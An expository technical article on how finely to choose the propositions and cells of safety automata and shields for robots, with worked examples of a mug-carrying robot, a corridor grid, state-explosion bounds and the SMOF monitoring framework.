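# How fine-grained should the propositions of a robot safety automaton be?

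## Propositions, automata and the shield built from them

A safety automaton is a finite-state machine that checks a robot's behaviour against a safety rule. At each time step it reads which propositions are true from a fixed list, called its vocabulary. A proposition is a statement such as "a person is near" or "the arm is extended". The automaton moves to a rejecting state once the robot has broken the rule. It cannot distinguish two situations in which the same propositions hold, whatever else differs between them. Whoever writes the rule therefore has to decide how many propositions to use and exactly when each one counts as true.

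The technique comes from formal methods, the branch of computer science that specifies and checks systems mathematically. An engineer can run the automaton as a monitor, which raises an alarm after a violation, or use it to compute a shield, which blocks or replaces actions that could lead to a violation. Shields have drawn most interest in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward, and some of the trials may be dangerous. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a 2025 review in *Communications of the ACM*, presents shielding as a way to make such programs provably safe both in training and in use.

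### From states to label words

A home robot that carries mugs might use two propositions, *near* (a person is near) and *fast* (the robot is moving fast), and follow the rule "always, if near then not fast". In linear temporal logic, the usual notation for rules about behaviour over time, this is G(near → ¬fast), where G means "always".

The designer must define "near" and "fast" with predicates, which are tests on measured quantities. Here, *near* is true when the closest person is less than 1 m away, and *fast* is true when the robot's speed is above 0.3 m/s. The robot's full state includes much more, such as its position, its joint angles and the weight of the mug. A labelling function maps each state to a label, the set of propositions true in that state. Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs (2026), in *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control*, point out that this function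 divides the state space into groups, one for each label. They also note that a proposition can concern the surroundings as well as the robot. For example, "The robot is at a safe distance from a human" can become false if either one moves.

Two propositions allow four labels: {} (neither is true), {near}, {fast} and {near, fast}. This set of all subsets is the alphabet of the automaton, and with n propositions it has 2ⁿ members. Vocabularies used in practice have more than two propositions. *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (Schön, Banse and colleagues, 2026) uses 36 for a mine rover: 20 places, eight actions, three sensor readings (gas, gold and a person nearby), four propositions about blasting, and one that is true while the battery charge is below 30%. One of the rover's rules, that it must hold still whenever a person is nearby, closely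 resembles the mug rule. In household robotics, *SENTINEL* (2025), a framework for evaluating the safety of robots that run on large pretrained models, prompts a language model to translate safety requirements into temporal logic, choosing propositions from a list supplied in advance. A requirement about anything missing from that list has no direct translation.

The sequence of labels a robot produces as it moves is its label word. Conventions differ on when a new letter begins. Tumova and colleagues start one whenever the label changes, and mention sampling at fixed intervals as a common alternative. The mug robot samples every half second. The choice affects rules that contain "next", because the next label change may come much later than the next sample.

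The theory assumes that labels are correct and does not cover faulty sensors. For example, if a person stands 0.8 m away, *near* is true at that step.

### The rule as an automaton

The mug rule is a safety formula, which means that any violation happens at a definite moment and nothing the robot does later can undo it. In *Runtime Verification*, Bollig (2026) defines a safety property as a formula for which every infinite word that violates it has a finite prefix that no continuation can extend into a word satisfying the formula. Such a prefix is called a bad prefix, a notion that *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (2026) credits to Kupferman and Vardi. "The robot eventually delivers the mug" is not a safety property, because the robot might still deliver the mug after any finite delay, so the formula has no bad prefix.

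The automaton for the mug rule has two states, *ok* and *broken*, and starts in *ok*. The labels {}, {near} and {fast} keep it in *ok*, and {near, fast} moves it to *broken*, where it stays whatever labels follow.

Suppose the robot crosses an empty kitchen, slows down as somebody walks in, speeds up again too early, and then stops after the person has left. Its label word over five steps might be

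{fast}, {}, {near}, {near, fast}, {}.

The automaton stays in *ok* for three steps, moves to *broken* at the fourth and remains there at the fifth, although by then the robot is standing still with nobody around. The first four letters are the shortest bad prefix of this word. More generally, Bollig proves that once a monitor has reached a definite verdict, no further observation changes it.

Two states are enough here because the rule concerns one moment at a time. A rule that links several moments needs states that record what happened earlier. In *Learning specifications for reactive synthesis with safety constraints*, Watanabe, Renninger and colleagues (2025) give an underwater vehicle the rule that it must always leave a coral reef within one step. Its automaton must record whether the vehicle was at a reef one step ago, because the label {coral} is allowed once but not twice in a row.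 They first build an automaton that accepts exactly the violating words, then swap its accepting and rejecting states. The mug rule would likewise need a third state if the robot also had to stay slow for one step after a person moved away.

### A model of the robot, and the product

The automaton alone detects a violation only when it happens. Preventing one requires some knowledge of what each action can lead to, but a real robot has infinitely many states. The usual remedy is an abstraction, a finite model that treats all the states in a group, called a cell, as a single state.

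Suppose the mug robot's designer divides the distance between robot and person into three bands: near (below 1 m), middle (from 1 m to just under 2 m) and far (2 m or more). Speed also has three levels: slow (at most 0.3 m/s), medium and full. Medium and full both count as *fast*. This gives nine cells, whose boundaries follow those of the propositions, so every cell has exactly one label. In each half-second step, the robot can keep its speed or change it by one level, and the distance can shrink or grow by at most 1 m.

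An abstraction that is to support a guarantee must include everything the real system can do, even if it also includes some things the system cannot do. In *Uppaal Coshy*, a paper on a tool that computes shields from grids of this kind, Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues (2025) draw a move from one cell to another if any state in the first can reach any state in the second. In the mug model, this means that a person in the middle band may always come within 1 m during the next step, even if they are walking away. Brorholt and colleagues state a theorem that a shield that is safe for the cells is also safe for the underlying system, if each state inherits the permitted actions of its cell. The theorem applies to the exact set of moves, but their tool estimates that set by simulating a finite number of points in each cell, so it can miss a rare transition. They check the finished shield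 statistically.

The product combines the abstraction with the automaton, and each of its states pairs a cell with an automaton state. When the robot acts, the abstraction moves to a new cell, and the automaton reads that cell's label and moves too. Nine cells and two automaton states give 18 pairs, but many are redundant because a run that reaches *broken* stays there wherever the robot goes. Merging all the broken pairs leaves eight states: the seven cells that do not violate the rule, each paired with *ok*, and a single *broken* state.

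### Solving the game

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gives the standard method for computing a shield from a product. The idea of a shield comes from *Shield Synthesis* (Bloem and others, 2015), which attached one to a reactive system such as a hardware design. That earlier shield corrected the system's outputs for at most a fixed number of consecutive steps once a violation had become unavoidable.

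Alshiekh and colleagues treat the product as a game between the robot, which picks actions, and its surroundings, which pick any outcome that the abstraction allows. Nobody supposes that people in a kitchen want to be hit. Casting them as an opponent is a way to obtain a guarantee that holds whatever they do. The calculation runs backwards from the violations:

1. Mark every product state in which the automaton is in its rejecting state.
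2. Mark every further state in which each available action has at least one possible outcome that is already marked.
3. Repeat the second step until it adds nothing new.
4. In each unmarked state, allow exactly those actions whose possible outcomes are all unmarked.

Let W₀ be the set of product states without a violation, and let Wₖ₊₁ contain the states v in Wₖ from which some action leads only to states in Wₖ. The sets shrink until Wₖ₊₁ = Wₖ, and this final set is the winning region W. The shield permits action a in state v if every successor of v under a lies in W.

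The second step deliberately treats the two sides differently. Hsain and Almuhammadi (2026) explain why in *Shielded Analysis*, which applies the same calculation to network defence: the opponent needs only one path to danger, while the defender is lost only when every move leads there. The work grows in proportion to the number of states and moves in the product. The round in which a state is removed gives the number of moves from that state to a violation when both sides play optimally.

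For the mug robot, the two cells that combine *near* with medium or full speed are violations from the start. The first round removes one more cell, middle distance at full speed. Braking there only slows the robot to medium, which still counts as *fast*, and the person may come within 1 m in the same half second. The second round removes nothing, because a robot at full speed in the far band can still brake to medium while the person is at least 1 m away, and then to slow. The resulting shield permits the following actions.

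| Distance to the person | Slow | Medium | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near (below 1 m) | brake, keep | rule broken | rule broken |
| Middle (1 m to under 2 m) | brake, keep | brake | removed in round one |
| Far (2 m or more) | brake, keep, speed up | brake, keep | brake |

When a robot is moving slowly 1.5 m from a person, the shield does not let it speed up. Speeding up would break no rule at that distance, but the person could step closer before the robot has slowed again. Alshiekh and colleagues regard this planning ahead as the method's real strength, and compare it to a car that has to brake long before a cliff.

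The paper's worked example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. Up to 1 litre flows out each second, and between 1 and 2 litres flow in each second while the inlet valve is open. The tank must neither run dry nor overflow, and the valve must stay open or closed for at least three seconds after each change. The product has 602 states after merging. The computed shield opens the valve when the water gets too low, until the level reaches 4 litres, and prevents it from opening above 93 litres. Neither threshold appears in the specification, but both follow from the flow rates and the three-second rule. Three seconds of inflow can add 6 litres, which takes the level from 93 to 99, the highest level labelled safe. Three seconds with the valve closed can drain 3 litres, which takes the level from 4 to 1.

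A shield can be placed before or after the program that chooses the actions. A shield placed before the program gives it a list of safe actions at every step, and the program picks one. A shield placed after the program lets each chosen action through unless it could lead to a violation, in which case the shield substitutes a safe one. The second arrangement also works with a program that has finished learning and doesn't take the shield into account.

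Alshiekh and colleagues prove that in both positions the shield enforces the rule and always leaves at least one action open. They also prove that it interferes as little as possible, meaning that it blocks an action only if that action could lead to a violation in some environment consistent with the abstraction. Both results depend on the abstraction. A shield built from a crude abstraction can still interfere a great deal, and the guarantee no longer holds if the environment behaves in a way the abstraction excludes.

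### What the designer decides

Once the product exists, a computer does the rest, but a designer has to use judgement in choosing the inputs, first the propositions and then their thresholds. A rule over *near* and *fast* cannot treat a mug of boiling tea differently from an empty one. A designer who wants that distinction has to add a proposition, which doubles the alphabet. Moving the threshold for *near* from 1 m to 1.5 m leaves the alphabet unchanged but changes which situations the rule covers.

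The choice of cells is separate from the choice of vocabulary and can matter as much. If the designer used only the four groups that the labels define, all states with the label {fast} would form one cell. Some of those states are at full speed in the middle band, so braking from that cell could end in a violation. The calculation would remove the whole cell, and the shield would hold the robot at slow speed for ever, even in an empty house. With the same rule and the same two propositions but nine cells, the robot may travel at medium speed while people are far away. If the designer also splits the far band at 3 m, the robot may travel at full speed beyond that line.

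A designer also chooses which quantities to leave out of the grid. Brorholt and colleagues allow this in their tool because every extra dimension requires more computation, but they warn that a careless omission can make the shield unsound. They consider it appropriate to omit a variable that always has the same value when the robot acts, or that only records a score. The weight of the mugs would not qualify if a loaded robot took longer to brake.

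There are five main proposals for making these choices. The first is to derive a small number of propositions from a hazard analysis, a systematic study of how the system could cause harm, before building an automaton. The second is to start with a coarse model and add a predicate only when a counterexample, a violation found in the model, shows that it is needed. The third is to focus on better measurements, such as a safe distance that varies with speed, on the grounds that they achieve more than extra symbols. The fourth is to accept a large vocabulary but split it into small or layered parts, so that no single automaton has to read all of it. The fifth is to have learned models suggest the predicates from data or from descriptions in ordinary language.

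## What a vocabulary that is too coarse or too fine costs

Engineers use "too coarse" in two senses. A vocabulary is too coarse when it leaves out a distinction that matters for harm. This creates a hidden hazard, a danger that produces the same label word as harmless behaviour, so no rule over the vocabulary can single it out. An abstraction is too coarse when its cells mix safe states with unsafe ones. This usually causes over-restriction, where the shield blocks safe actions because the abstraction doesn't separate them from unsafe ones. Over-restriction is easy to notice because the robot keeps stopping for no good reason. A hidden hazard is harder to find because it leaves no trace in the model, and smaller cells don't expose it.

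### Why no rule can catch a hidden hazard

Suppose that on Monday the mug robot carries boiling tea past a seated person at 0.2 m/s, and some of it slops onto the person's arm. On Tuesday it carries an empty mug along the same path at the same speed. With only *near* and *fast* in the vocabulary, both runs produce the label word

{}, {near}, {near}, {}.

Every safety automaton over this vocabulary treats the two days alike, for the following reason:

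1. The automaton starts both runs in the same state.
2. If it is in the same state in both runs after some number of steps, it reads the same label next, and so moves to the same next state.
3. It is therefore in the same state after every step, and it rejects both runs or neither.

This argument holds for any rule and any number of states in the automaton. If the designer accepts both runs, somebody gets scalded, but rejecting both, for example with the rule "never near", also prevents the robot from handing anybody an empty mug. A vocabulary that is too coarse can therefore cause either missed dangers or needless stops, depending on how the designer resolves the ambiguity.

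A more detailed model of the robot would not help. If the abstraction recorded the mug's weight to the gram and its temperature to the degree, the product states on Monday and Tuesday would differ, but the automaton would still be in *ok* on both days. The shield calculation would therefore have no violation to work back from.

Sampling can hide a hazard in the same way. A person who is 1.2 m away at two consecutive samples, half a second apart, may have leaned in to 0.8 m between them, but the label word will not contain *near*.

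Bollig treats a more general form of the problem, in which an observer sees only some of the propositions that hold at each step. If σ is the full label and AP′ is the set of visible propositions, the observer sees σ ∩ AP′. A fault is diagnosable if, whenever it occurs, the observer eventually knows it has. In one of Bollig's example systems, the observer sees the label {p} at every step whether or not a fault has occurred, and so can never detect one. In another, a second proposition r becomes true two steps after every fault and never otherwise, so an observer who knows this can infer the fault from r.

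### What the history of a run can add

An automaton reads the whole label word, so it can sometimes distinguish two states with the same current label. Suppose the designer adds the propositions *at kettle* and *mug down*. A new rule could then require the robot, after visiting the kettle, to stay at least 1 m from people until it has put the mug down. The label is {near} on both days when the robot passes the person, but Monday's word contains {at kettle} earlier, and an automaton with one more state can record that.

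This works only while the robot's history reliably indicates the missing fact. If somebody pours coffee straight into the mug, the history contains no visit to the kettle and the hazard is hidden again. The distinguishing label must also come early enough. In Bollig's example the observer detects the error two steps late, and in a variant the delay has no upper limit, although the observer always detects the error eventually. Late detection may be acceptable for a monitor that reports faults to a technician, but a shield has to act before the harm, so a wet-floor sensor that responds after the tea has spilled doesn't help it.

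Longer memory also makes the model larger. With four labels, there are 4⁵ = 1,024 possible sequences of the last five labels. *Data-driven memory-dependent abstractions of dynamical systems* (2022) refines a model by increasing the number of past outputs it uses. The paper shows that longer memory gives a better approximation under some assumptions, but notes that an exact model may need infinite memory.

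### When coarse cells cost freedom of movement and not safety

A coarse abstraction, unlike a coarse vocabulary, does no harm to safety as long as the model includes every possible move between cells, as the mug robot's does, and any cell with an unsafe part counts as unsafe.

To see why this is enough, suppose the robot is in a safe state s inside an unmarked cell C, and the shield permits action a. The robot moves to some state s′ in a cell C′. The model includes every move that at least one state in a cell can make, so it includes the move from C to C′ under a. The shield permits a only if every cell it can lead to is unmarked, so C′ is unmarked. An unmarked cell lies entirely within the safe region, so s′ is safe. The same argument applies to the next step, and it holds for cells of any size. Reissig, Weber and Rungger (2015), in *Feedback Refinement Relations for the Synthesis of Symbolic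 Controllers*, study the relation between system and model that lets a controller work from the cell instead of the precise state.

Larger cells make the shield more restrictive. They contain more states, so they have more outgoing moves and are more likely to touch the unsafe region. Delimpaltadakis and Gleizer (2025) observe in *An Information Theory of Finite Abstractions and their Fundamental Scalability Limits* that if a single cell covers everything, the model allows the system to go anywhere. No action is then provably safe. This can also happen with a grid that looks reasonable. In *Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation*, Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues (2024) describe a point that circles an obstacle forever without touching it, and a grid on which the calculation still marks every cell as unsafe. The guarantee covers only runs that start in an unmarked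 cell, so it covers no runs on this grid.

The same asymmetry appears when the rule allows a small probability of violation. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues compute a shield on a finite abstraction and prove that every policy it admits respects the limit on that probability. To prove that the shield also admits policies close to the best safe one, they must also assume that each sequence of abstract states and actions corresponds to at most one sequence of real states. Otherwise the best policy might act differently in two real states that the abstraction has merged, and the shield might be unable to certify that policy as safe.

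When a cell straddles the boundary of a proposition, the designer should give it the label that restricts the robot more. The mug rule is stricter when *near* is true, so a cell should be labeled *near* if any part of it lies within 1 m of the person. Under the rule "move only while the gate is closed", a cell should be labeled *closed* only if the gate is closed in all of it. If one rule restricts the robot when a proposition is true and another restricts it when the same proposition is false, neither label is safe for both rules. The model must then allow for either label, or the designer must split the cell along the boundary.

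### A robot in a corridor

The effect of a vocabulary that is too coarse or too fine can be calculated exactly in a small example. A robot drives towards the wall at the end of a 5 m corridor. At each step it can stay still or advance by between 0.2 and 0.4 m. Any position less than 0.5 m from the wall is unsafe. Advancing is therefore safe exactly when the robot is at least 0.9 m from the wall, because the longest possible step then leaves it at least 0.5 m away.

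With cells of 1 m, the cell nearest the wall covers 0 to 1 m, and all of it counts as unsafe because part of it is. From the next cell, 1 to 2 m, an advance could end at 0.6 m, in the unsafe cell, so the shield blocks it. The shield blocks it even at 1.9 m, where the robot could not come closer than 1.5 m. From the third cell, which starts at 2.0 m, an advance ends at 1.6 m or more, so the shield permits it. The robot will therefore come to rest between 1.6 and 2.0 m from the wall and cannot reach a charging socket 1.2 m from the wall.

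The same calculation for other cells gives the following results.

| Cells | Number of cells | Counts as unsafe | Robot may advance from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 5 | below 1.0 m | 2.0 m |
| 1 m, shifted by half a metre | 6 | below 0.5 m | 1.5 m |
| 0.5 m | 10 | below 0.5 m | 1.0 m |
| 0.3 m | 17 | below 0.6 m | 1.2 m |
| 0.1 m | 50 | below 0.5 m | 0.9 m |
| Boundaries at 0.5 m and 0.9 m only | 3 | below 0.5 m | 0.9 m |

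Finer cells usually help, but cells of 0.3 m do worse than cells of 0.5 m because the unsafe region ends at 0.5 m, which is not a multiple of 0.3 m. The cell from 0.3 to 0.6 m is therefore partly unsafe, which pushes the forbidden region outwards by 10 cm. Three cells do as well as fifty of equal width if one boundary lies at the edge of the unsafe region and the other lies one longest step further out. Even shifting 1 m cells by half a metre gains the robot 50 cm. Uppaal Coshy, the tool of Brorholt and colleagues, therefore lets users set both the cell width and an offset that moves the boundaries in each dimension of the grid.

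All these shields are safe because they meet the soundness condition. But if the designer labels each 1 m cell by its centre, all five cells count as safe, because even the centre of the cell nearest the wall is at 0.5 m, which is just safe. The model then no longer contains the hazard, and the shield lets the robot advance until it hits the wall. With 0.2 m cells, the same labelling would let the robot advance from 0.8 m and end up 0.4 m from the wall. With 0.5 m cells it would be harmless, because a cell boundary happens to lie at the edge of the unsafe region.

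Missing moves are just as dangerous, and a finer grid can make matters worse. Suppose the designer assumes that every advance covers exactly 0.2 m. With 1 m cells, the shield still blocks any advance that starts less than 2.0 m from the wall, and with 0.5 m cells it blocks any that starts less than 1.0 m away. In both cases the extra margin happens to cover the error. With 0.1 m cells, the shield permits an advance from 0.7 m, and a real step of 0.4 m would leave the robot 0.3 m from the wall. A finer grid therefore needs a correspondingly more accurate model of how the robot moves.

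The position of the boundaries in the corridor matters more than their number. But the designer had to know the robot's longest step in advance to place them by hand, and most robots are harder to predict than this one.

### How fast labels and cells multiply

Using many propositions and small cells would avoid both faults, but each new proposition can double the number of labels. Ten propositions allow 1,024 labels, twenty allow about a million, and the mine rover's 36 allow about 69 billion.

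Many of these labels can never occur. If the rover is always in exactly one of its 20 places and performs exactly one of its eight actions, only the other eight propositions can vary freely, and at most 20 × 8 × 2⁸ = 40,960 labels remain. Thresholds on a single quantity also add few labels. A designer who adds "below 2 m" and "below 3 m" to "below 1 m" gets four possible labels instead of eight, because a person within 1 m is also within 2 m and 3 m. In general, m thresholds on one quantity give m + 1 labels. Propositions about unrelated things, such as the weight of the mug and the state of the door, can hold in any combination, so each one added doubles the number of labels.

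A grid with k cells in each of d dimensions has kᵈ cells in total. A computer can easily handle the fifty cells of the finest corridor grid. But an arm with six joints needs six dimensions for the angles alone, and fifty cells per dimension would make 50⁶, or about 15.6 billion. Five per dimension would make 15,625. Halving the width of the cells in every dimension multiplies their number by 2ᵈ, which is 64 for the six angles and 4,096 if the grid also covers the six joint speeds.

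Delimpaltadakis and Gleizer prove that no choice of cell shape avoids this growth for deterministic systems without control inputs. They use the theory of lossy compression, treating an abstraction as a compressed description of the system's trajectories. For N cells and an n-dimensional state space, their lower bound on the mean squared deviation between a trajectory and its description shrinks in proportion to N^(−2/n). With six dimensions, halving the corresponding bound on the root-mean-square deviation therefore takes 64 times as many cells.

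However, the bound concerns accuracy averaged over all trajectories, which a shield does not need. The three-cell model of the corridor is very inaccurate beyond 0.9 m, where one cell covers more than four metres, yet its shield is still the best possible. The bound is therefore a strong argument against making a grid fine everywhere, but a much weaker one against adding cells where the permitted actions change.

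### How fast automaton states multiply

Adding a proposition does not necessarily make the automaton larger. If no rule mentions the proposition, changing its value never changes a verdict, so two label words that differ only in that proposition lead to the same state of the minimal automaton, the smallest one that enforces the rules. Adding the proposition doubles the number of labels but leaves the number of states unchanged. The abstraction need not grow either. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a workflow that first discards every feature of the state that is irrelevant to the rule, which can make the model much smaller.

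An automaton grows with the number of past events it must distinguish. Ten invariants that each forbid one thing at all times, such as entering the nursery or tipping the mug, combine into one long invariant. The automaton needs only one non-rejecting state for them, because earlier events don't affect what the rules forbid now.

Ten rules of the form "after p, never q", such as "after touching raw meat, never touch the salad", can require 1,024 non-rejecting states. For each rule, the automaton must record whether p has happened. If the ten rules use twenty different, unrelated propositions, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations of events that may have happened so far. Each combination needs its own state because any two differ in whether p has happened for at least one rule, and if q happens next, it breaks that rule in only one of the two cases.

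Adding a rejecting state to this automaton and pairing it with a grid of a million cells gives a product of about a billion states. If all ten rules share the same p, or all share the same q, the automaton needs only two non-rejecting states. The designer can therefore learn more from working out what the automaton has to track for each rule than from counting propositions.

The worst case is far larger. In *Model Checking of Safety Properties*, Kupferman and Vardi (2010) prove that the size of the automaton for the bad prefixes of a temporal-logic safety formula can be doubly exponential in the formula's length n. The upper bound is 2 to the power 2^O(n), and some formulas require at least 2 to the power 2^Ω(√n). Their proof uses words made of blocks of bits and a rule that, in simplified form, requires the next block after a certain signal to be one that has not appeared before. An automaton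 that enforces this rule must record which blocks have appeared. Three-bit blocks have eight possible values, which form 2⁸ = 256 possible sets. Five-bit blocks have 32 possible values and more than four billion sets, although the formula grows only with the square of the block length. A delivery robot would face such a rule if it had to go to a room it had not yet visited when it received a signal.

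Rules for robots rarely look like this, and Tumova and colleagues note that the standard translation usually produces automata much smaller than the worst case. These automata are nondeterministic, meaning they may have several possible next states for the same label, and their size is at most exponential in the length of the formula. Kupferman and Vardi show that for natural safety formulas, such an automaton is enough to detect every violation when checking a finished system. But the game solved to build a shield generally needs a deterministic automaton, with one next state for each label, and converting to one can make its size doubly exponential in the length of the formula.

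Time limits are a more common source of growth in practice. Heim and Dimitrova (2023), in *Taming Large Bounds in Synthesis from Bounded-Liveness Specifications*, give the example of an office door that must stay locked at night and must eventually open if there is a fire. A controller can satisfy this specification by waiting until morning to open the door. "Eventually" is too coarse, so the designer has to replace it with a number. But a limit of one hour is 7,200 steps for a robot that samples every half second, and 360,000 steps for one that samples every 10 milliseconds. The number 7,200 takes only 13 binary digits to write, but the usual translation expands it into thousands of nested "next" operators, which makes the formula exponentially longer than the number. Heim and Dimitrova keep the limit as a countdown timer instead, and their method outperformed existing tools on specifications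 with large limits.

### What symbolic encodings save

Their timers are one case of a general technique, which is to describe an automaton by formulas instead of listing its states. The ten rules "after p, never q" show how much this can save. They use twenty propositions, so there are 1,048,576 labels. An explicit table with an entry for every label in each of the 1,024 non-rejecting states would have more than a billion entries. A symbolic version uses ten memory bits m₁ to m₁₀, one for each rule. Bit mᵢ becomes true once pᵢ has occurred and stays true afterwards:

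mᵢ′ = mᵢ ∨ pᵢ.

A violation occurs when mᵢ and qᵢ are both true for some i, so eleven short formulas replace the table, and a person can check them by reading them.

*Reactive Synthesis from Extended Bounded Response LTL Specifications* (2020) describes symbolic automata as exponentially more compact than explicit ones in many cases. In the worst case, they reduce the size from doubly to singly exponential. According to *Symbolic Solution of Emerson-Lei Games for Reactive Synthesis* (2023), the symbolic automaton for a safety formula is exponential in the length of the formula, while an explicit list of its states would be doubly exponential.

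A computer can also solve the safety game without listing the states. In *A Symbolic Approach to Safety LTL Synthesis*, Zhu, Tabajara and colleagues (2017) represent the set of winning states as a Boolean formula and store it as a binary decision diagram, a compressed graph of the formula's truth table. Each round does the same calculation as for the mug robot, but by rewriting the formula. In their tests, an explicit method of their own beat two existing tools on small formulas, and the symbolic method performed best overall.

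The savings depend on how regular the problem is, since a decision diagram can itself become too large to handle. Kupferman and Vardi warn that even clever symbolic methods fail on many large systems, and Heim and Dimitrova report that building the deterministic automaton remains the bottleneck for large safety formulas. A compact encoding of the rules also does not make a fine grid quick to construct. The moves between cells come from the robot's physics, and a tool that simulates points in every cell must visit every cell before anything can be compressed. Dividing each of the arm's six angles and six speeds into ten intervals gives 10¹² cells, and at a millisecond per cell the simulation would take more than thirty years.

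## The view that hazard analysis should supply a few symbols

A designer can avoid a grid of 10¹² cells by starting from the harm a robot could do rather than from its physics. On this view, engineers work out how the robot could hurt somebody, then include a proposition only if it is needed to state a rule against one of those harms. The most developed version is SMOF, the Safety Monitoring Framework of LAAS-CNRS, a public research laboratory in Toulouse. According to LAAS-CNRS's *Safety monitors for critical autonomous systems*, the laboratory has applied SMOF to a Kuka manufacturing robot, a Sterela robot that maintains airport lights and a Kuhn robot that feeds livestock.

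A SMOF monitor is separate from the robot's main control software and has its own sensors. It resembles a shield placed after the program, but it tracks a few measured quantities rather than checking each chosen action. It intervenes, for example by braking, when those quantities approach a dangerous combination. Machin, Dufossé and colleagues (2014), in *Specifying Safety Monitors for Autonomous Systems Using Model-Checking*, argue that an autonomous robot's software is too complex to be free of faults, whereas a simple, independent monitor is easier to verify.

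### From a hazard to a warning state

The process starts with a hazard analysis called HAZOP-UML. HAZOP dates from the 1970s and is common in the process industries, where analysts combine each parameter of a plant with guide words such as "no", "more" and "reverse". For example, "flow" and "reverse" suggest a product running backwards through a pipe. *Hazard analysis of human–robot interactions with HAZOP–UML* (Guiochet, 2016) applies the guide words to diagrams in UML, a standard notation in software engineering. The diagrams show what people do with the robot, under which conditions, and what messages pass between them. For a walking aid that helps patients to stand up, one condition is that the robot is in front of the patient. Combining this condition with "no" describes a situation in which the patient tries to stand while the robot is in the wrong place, and may fall.

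Engineers then reword each hazard that a monitor could prevent as a safety invariant, a formula over measured quantities that must hold at all times. The Kuka robot, for example, has an arm on a mobile platform and could hit somebody if it drove with the arm extended. If v is the speed of the platform and V₀ is the limit for driving with an extended arm, the invariant is

v < V₀ ∨ *arm folded*.

SMOF treats any state that violates the invariant as catastrophic and assumes no recovery is possible. Its automaton needs only two states, like the one for the mug rule, so the size of the product depends on how finely the designer divides the measured quantities.

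SMOF divides a quantity at the invariant's threshold and again at a margin before it. With a margin of width m, speed falls into three classes: below V₀ − m, from V₀ − m to just under V₀, and V₀ or more. These classes are both the vocabulary and the cells, so every cell has its own label. A warning state satisfies the invariant but could lead to a violation in one step, and the monitor intervenes only in such states. In the three-cell model of the corridor, the middle cell would be the warning state.

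Masson (2019), in *Safety Monitoring for Autonomous Systems*, explains that the width of a margin comes from a worst-case analysis of the robot's dynamics and the monitor's reaction time. Suppose a robot drives at up to 1.4 m/s towards a forbidden area, the monitor takes 0.2 seconds to react, and the brakes slow the robot by 1 m/s every second. The robot travels 0.28 m before the brakes act and 1.4²/2 = 0.98 m while braking, so the margin must be at least 1.26 m. This fixed margin also stops a robot that is moving slowly, even though it could halt within a few centimetres. Some quantities allow no margin because they have no intermediate values, as when a sensor reports only whether the arm is folded or extended. *Safety Trigger Conditions for Critical Autonomous Systems* gives conditions under which a margin exists and proposes an alternative for cases without one.

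The designer describes each intervention by its effect and its preconditions. Braking keeps the speed from rising to the next class, but is certain to work only if the speed has just entered the margin. A robot that has been in the margin for some time may already be too close to the limit to brake in time. Similarly, locking the arm in its folded position works only if the arm is folded.

### Keeping the robot useful

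A strategy assigns a set of interventions, possibly empty, to each warning state. A monitor that kept the brakes on for ever would prevent most accidents and make the robot useless, so SMOF also requires a strategy to be permissive. It expresses both requirements in computation tree logic, a notation for the many possible futures that branch off from each state. AG means "in every state of every future", and EF means "at some point in at least one future". A strategy is safe if it satisfies AG ¬*catastrophic*. It is permissive if, for every non-catastrophic state s, it satisfies

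AG EF s,

so that the robot can still get to s from wherever it happens to be. SMOF calls this universal permissiveness. A weaker version, EF s, requires only that the robot can reach s from its starting state, and so allows an intervention to leave the robot stuck. Machin and colleagues also check whether the robot can remain in s, because it can't do any work in a state that it only passes through while braking.

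Reachability is a rough measure of usefulness. A robot that brakes fifty times on the way to a shelf passes the test as long as it can get there. The test is also too strict in one respect, because it covers every physically possible state, including many that the robot's work never requires. LAAS-CNRS reports that this strictness is often the reason when SMOF finds no solution. Masson therefore developed a template that lets engineers limit the requirement to the states that the robot's tasks involve.

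The Kuka rule shows how the two requirements interact. Suppose the monitor can only brake. It must then keep the platform below V₀ even when the arm is folded, because the arm could extend at high speed and the brakes would act too late. This strategy is safe, but the robot can never drive fast, and SMOF reports that no permissive strategy exists. After Masson's predecessors had added a second intervention, which stops a folded arm from extending, SMOF found exactly one:

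| Speed of the platform | Arm folded | Arm extended |
|---|---|---|
| Below the margin | no intervention | no intervention |
| Within the margin | lock the arm | brake |
| V₀ or more | lock the arm | catastrophic |

More speed thresholds would not have helped. The vocabulary already distinguished driving fast with the arm folded, which the designer wanted to allow, from driving fast with the arm extended, but the monitor could not stop the robot from moving from one to the other. A sensor measuring how far the arm had moved might have been an alternative, but only if the platform could slow down before the arm passed the platform's edge.

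This suggests a test for a designer whose robot stops too often. If a wanted situation and a dangerous one have the same label, a proposition is missing. If their labels differ but no intervention blocks the step between them, the designer has to add an intervention or give up the wanted situation. Masson considers giving it up reasonable in the Kuka case, since the robot may not need to exceed V₀ to carry objects around a factory.

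A new proposition can sometimes make up for a missing intervention. Another rule forbids the Kuka robot to tilt a box in its gripper beyond a certain angle, because parts could fall out of the open top. The monitor could stop the arm from rotating but had no control over the gripper, so it couldn't prevent the robot from picking up a box with the gripper already tilted. One remedy was to lift the rule inside the storage area, where the industrial partner considered falling parts less dangerous because they would not fall far. This requires a proposition about the robot's location and gives less protection. The other remedy was to add a lock that keeps the gripper from closing while it is tilted, which leaves the original rule unchanged.

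### Four reasons to admit a variable

Masson leaves the choice of variables to the engineer's expertise. But the SMOF models include variables for four recognisable reasons, which a designer can use as a checklist.

| Reason for including a variable or threshold | Example | Cost of leaving it out |
|---|---|---|
| It defines the catastrophe | Arm position in the Kuka rule | The danger is hidden, or the robot must always drive slowly |
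| It provides a margin | A second threshold on speed | The monitor reacts too late |
| It describes an intervention's effect or precondition | Speed in the rule about prohibited zones | The model cannot represent what stopping does |
| It expresses a physical constraint | Gripper position in the rule about sliding boxes | The model includes impossible moves, so the monitor intervenes too often |

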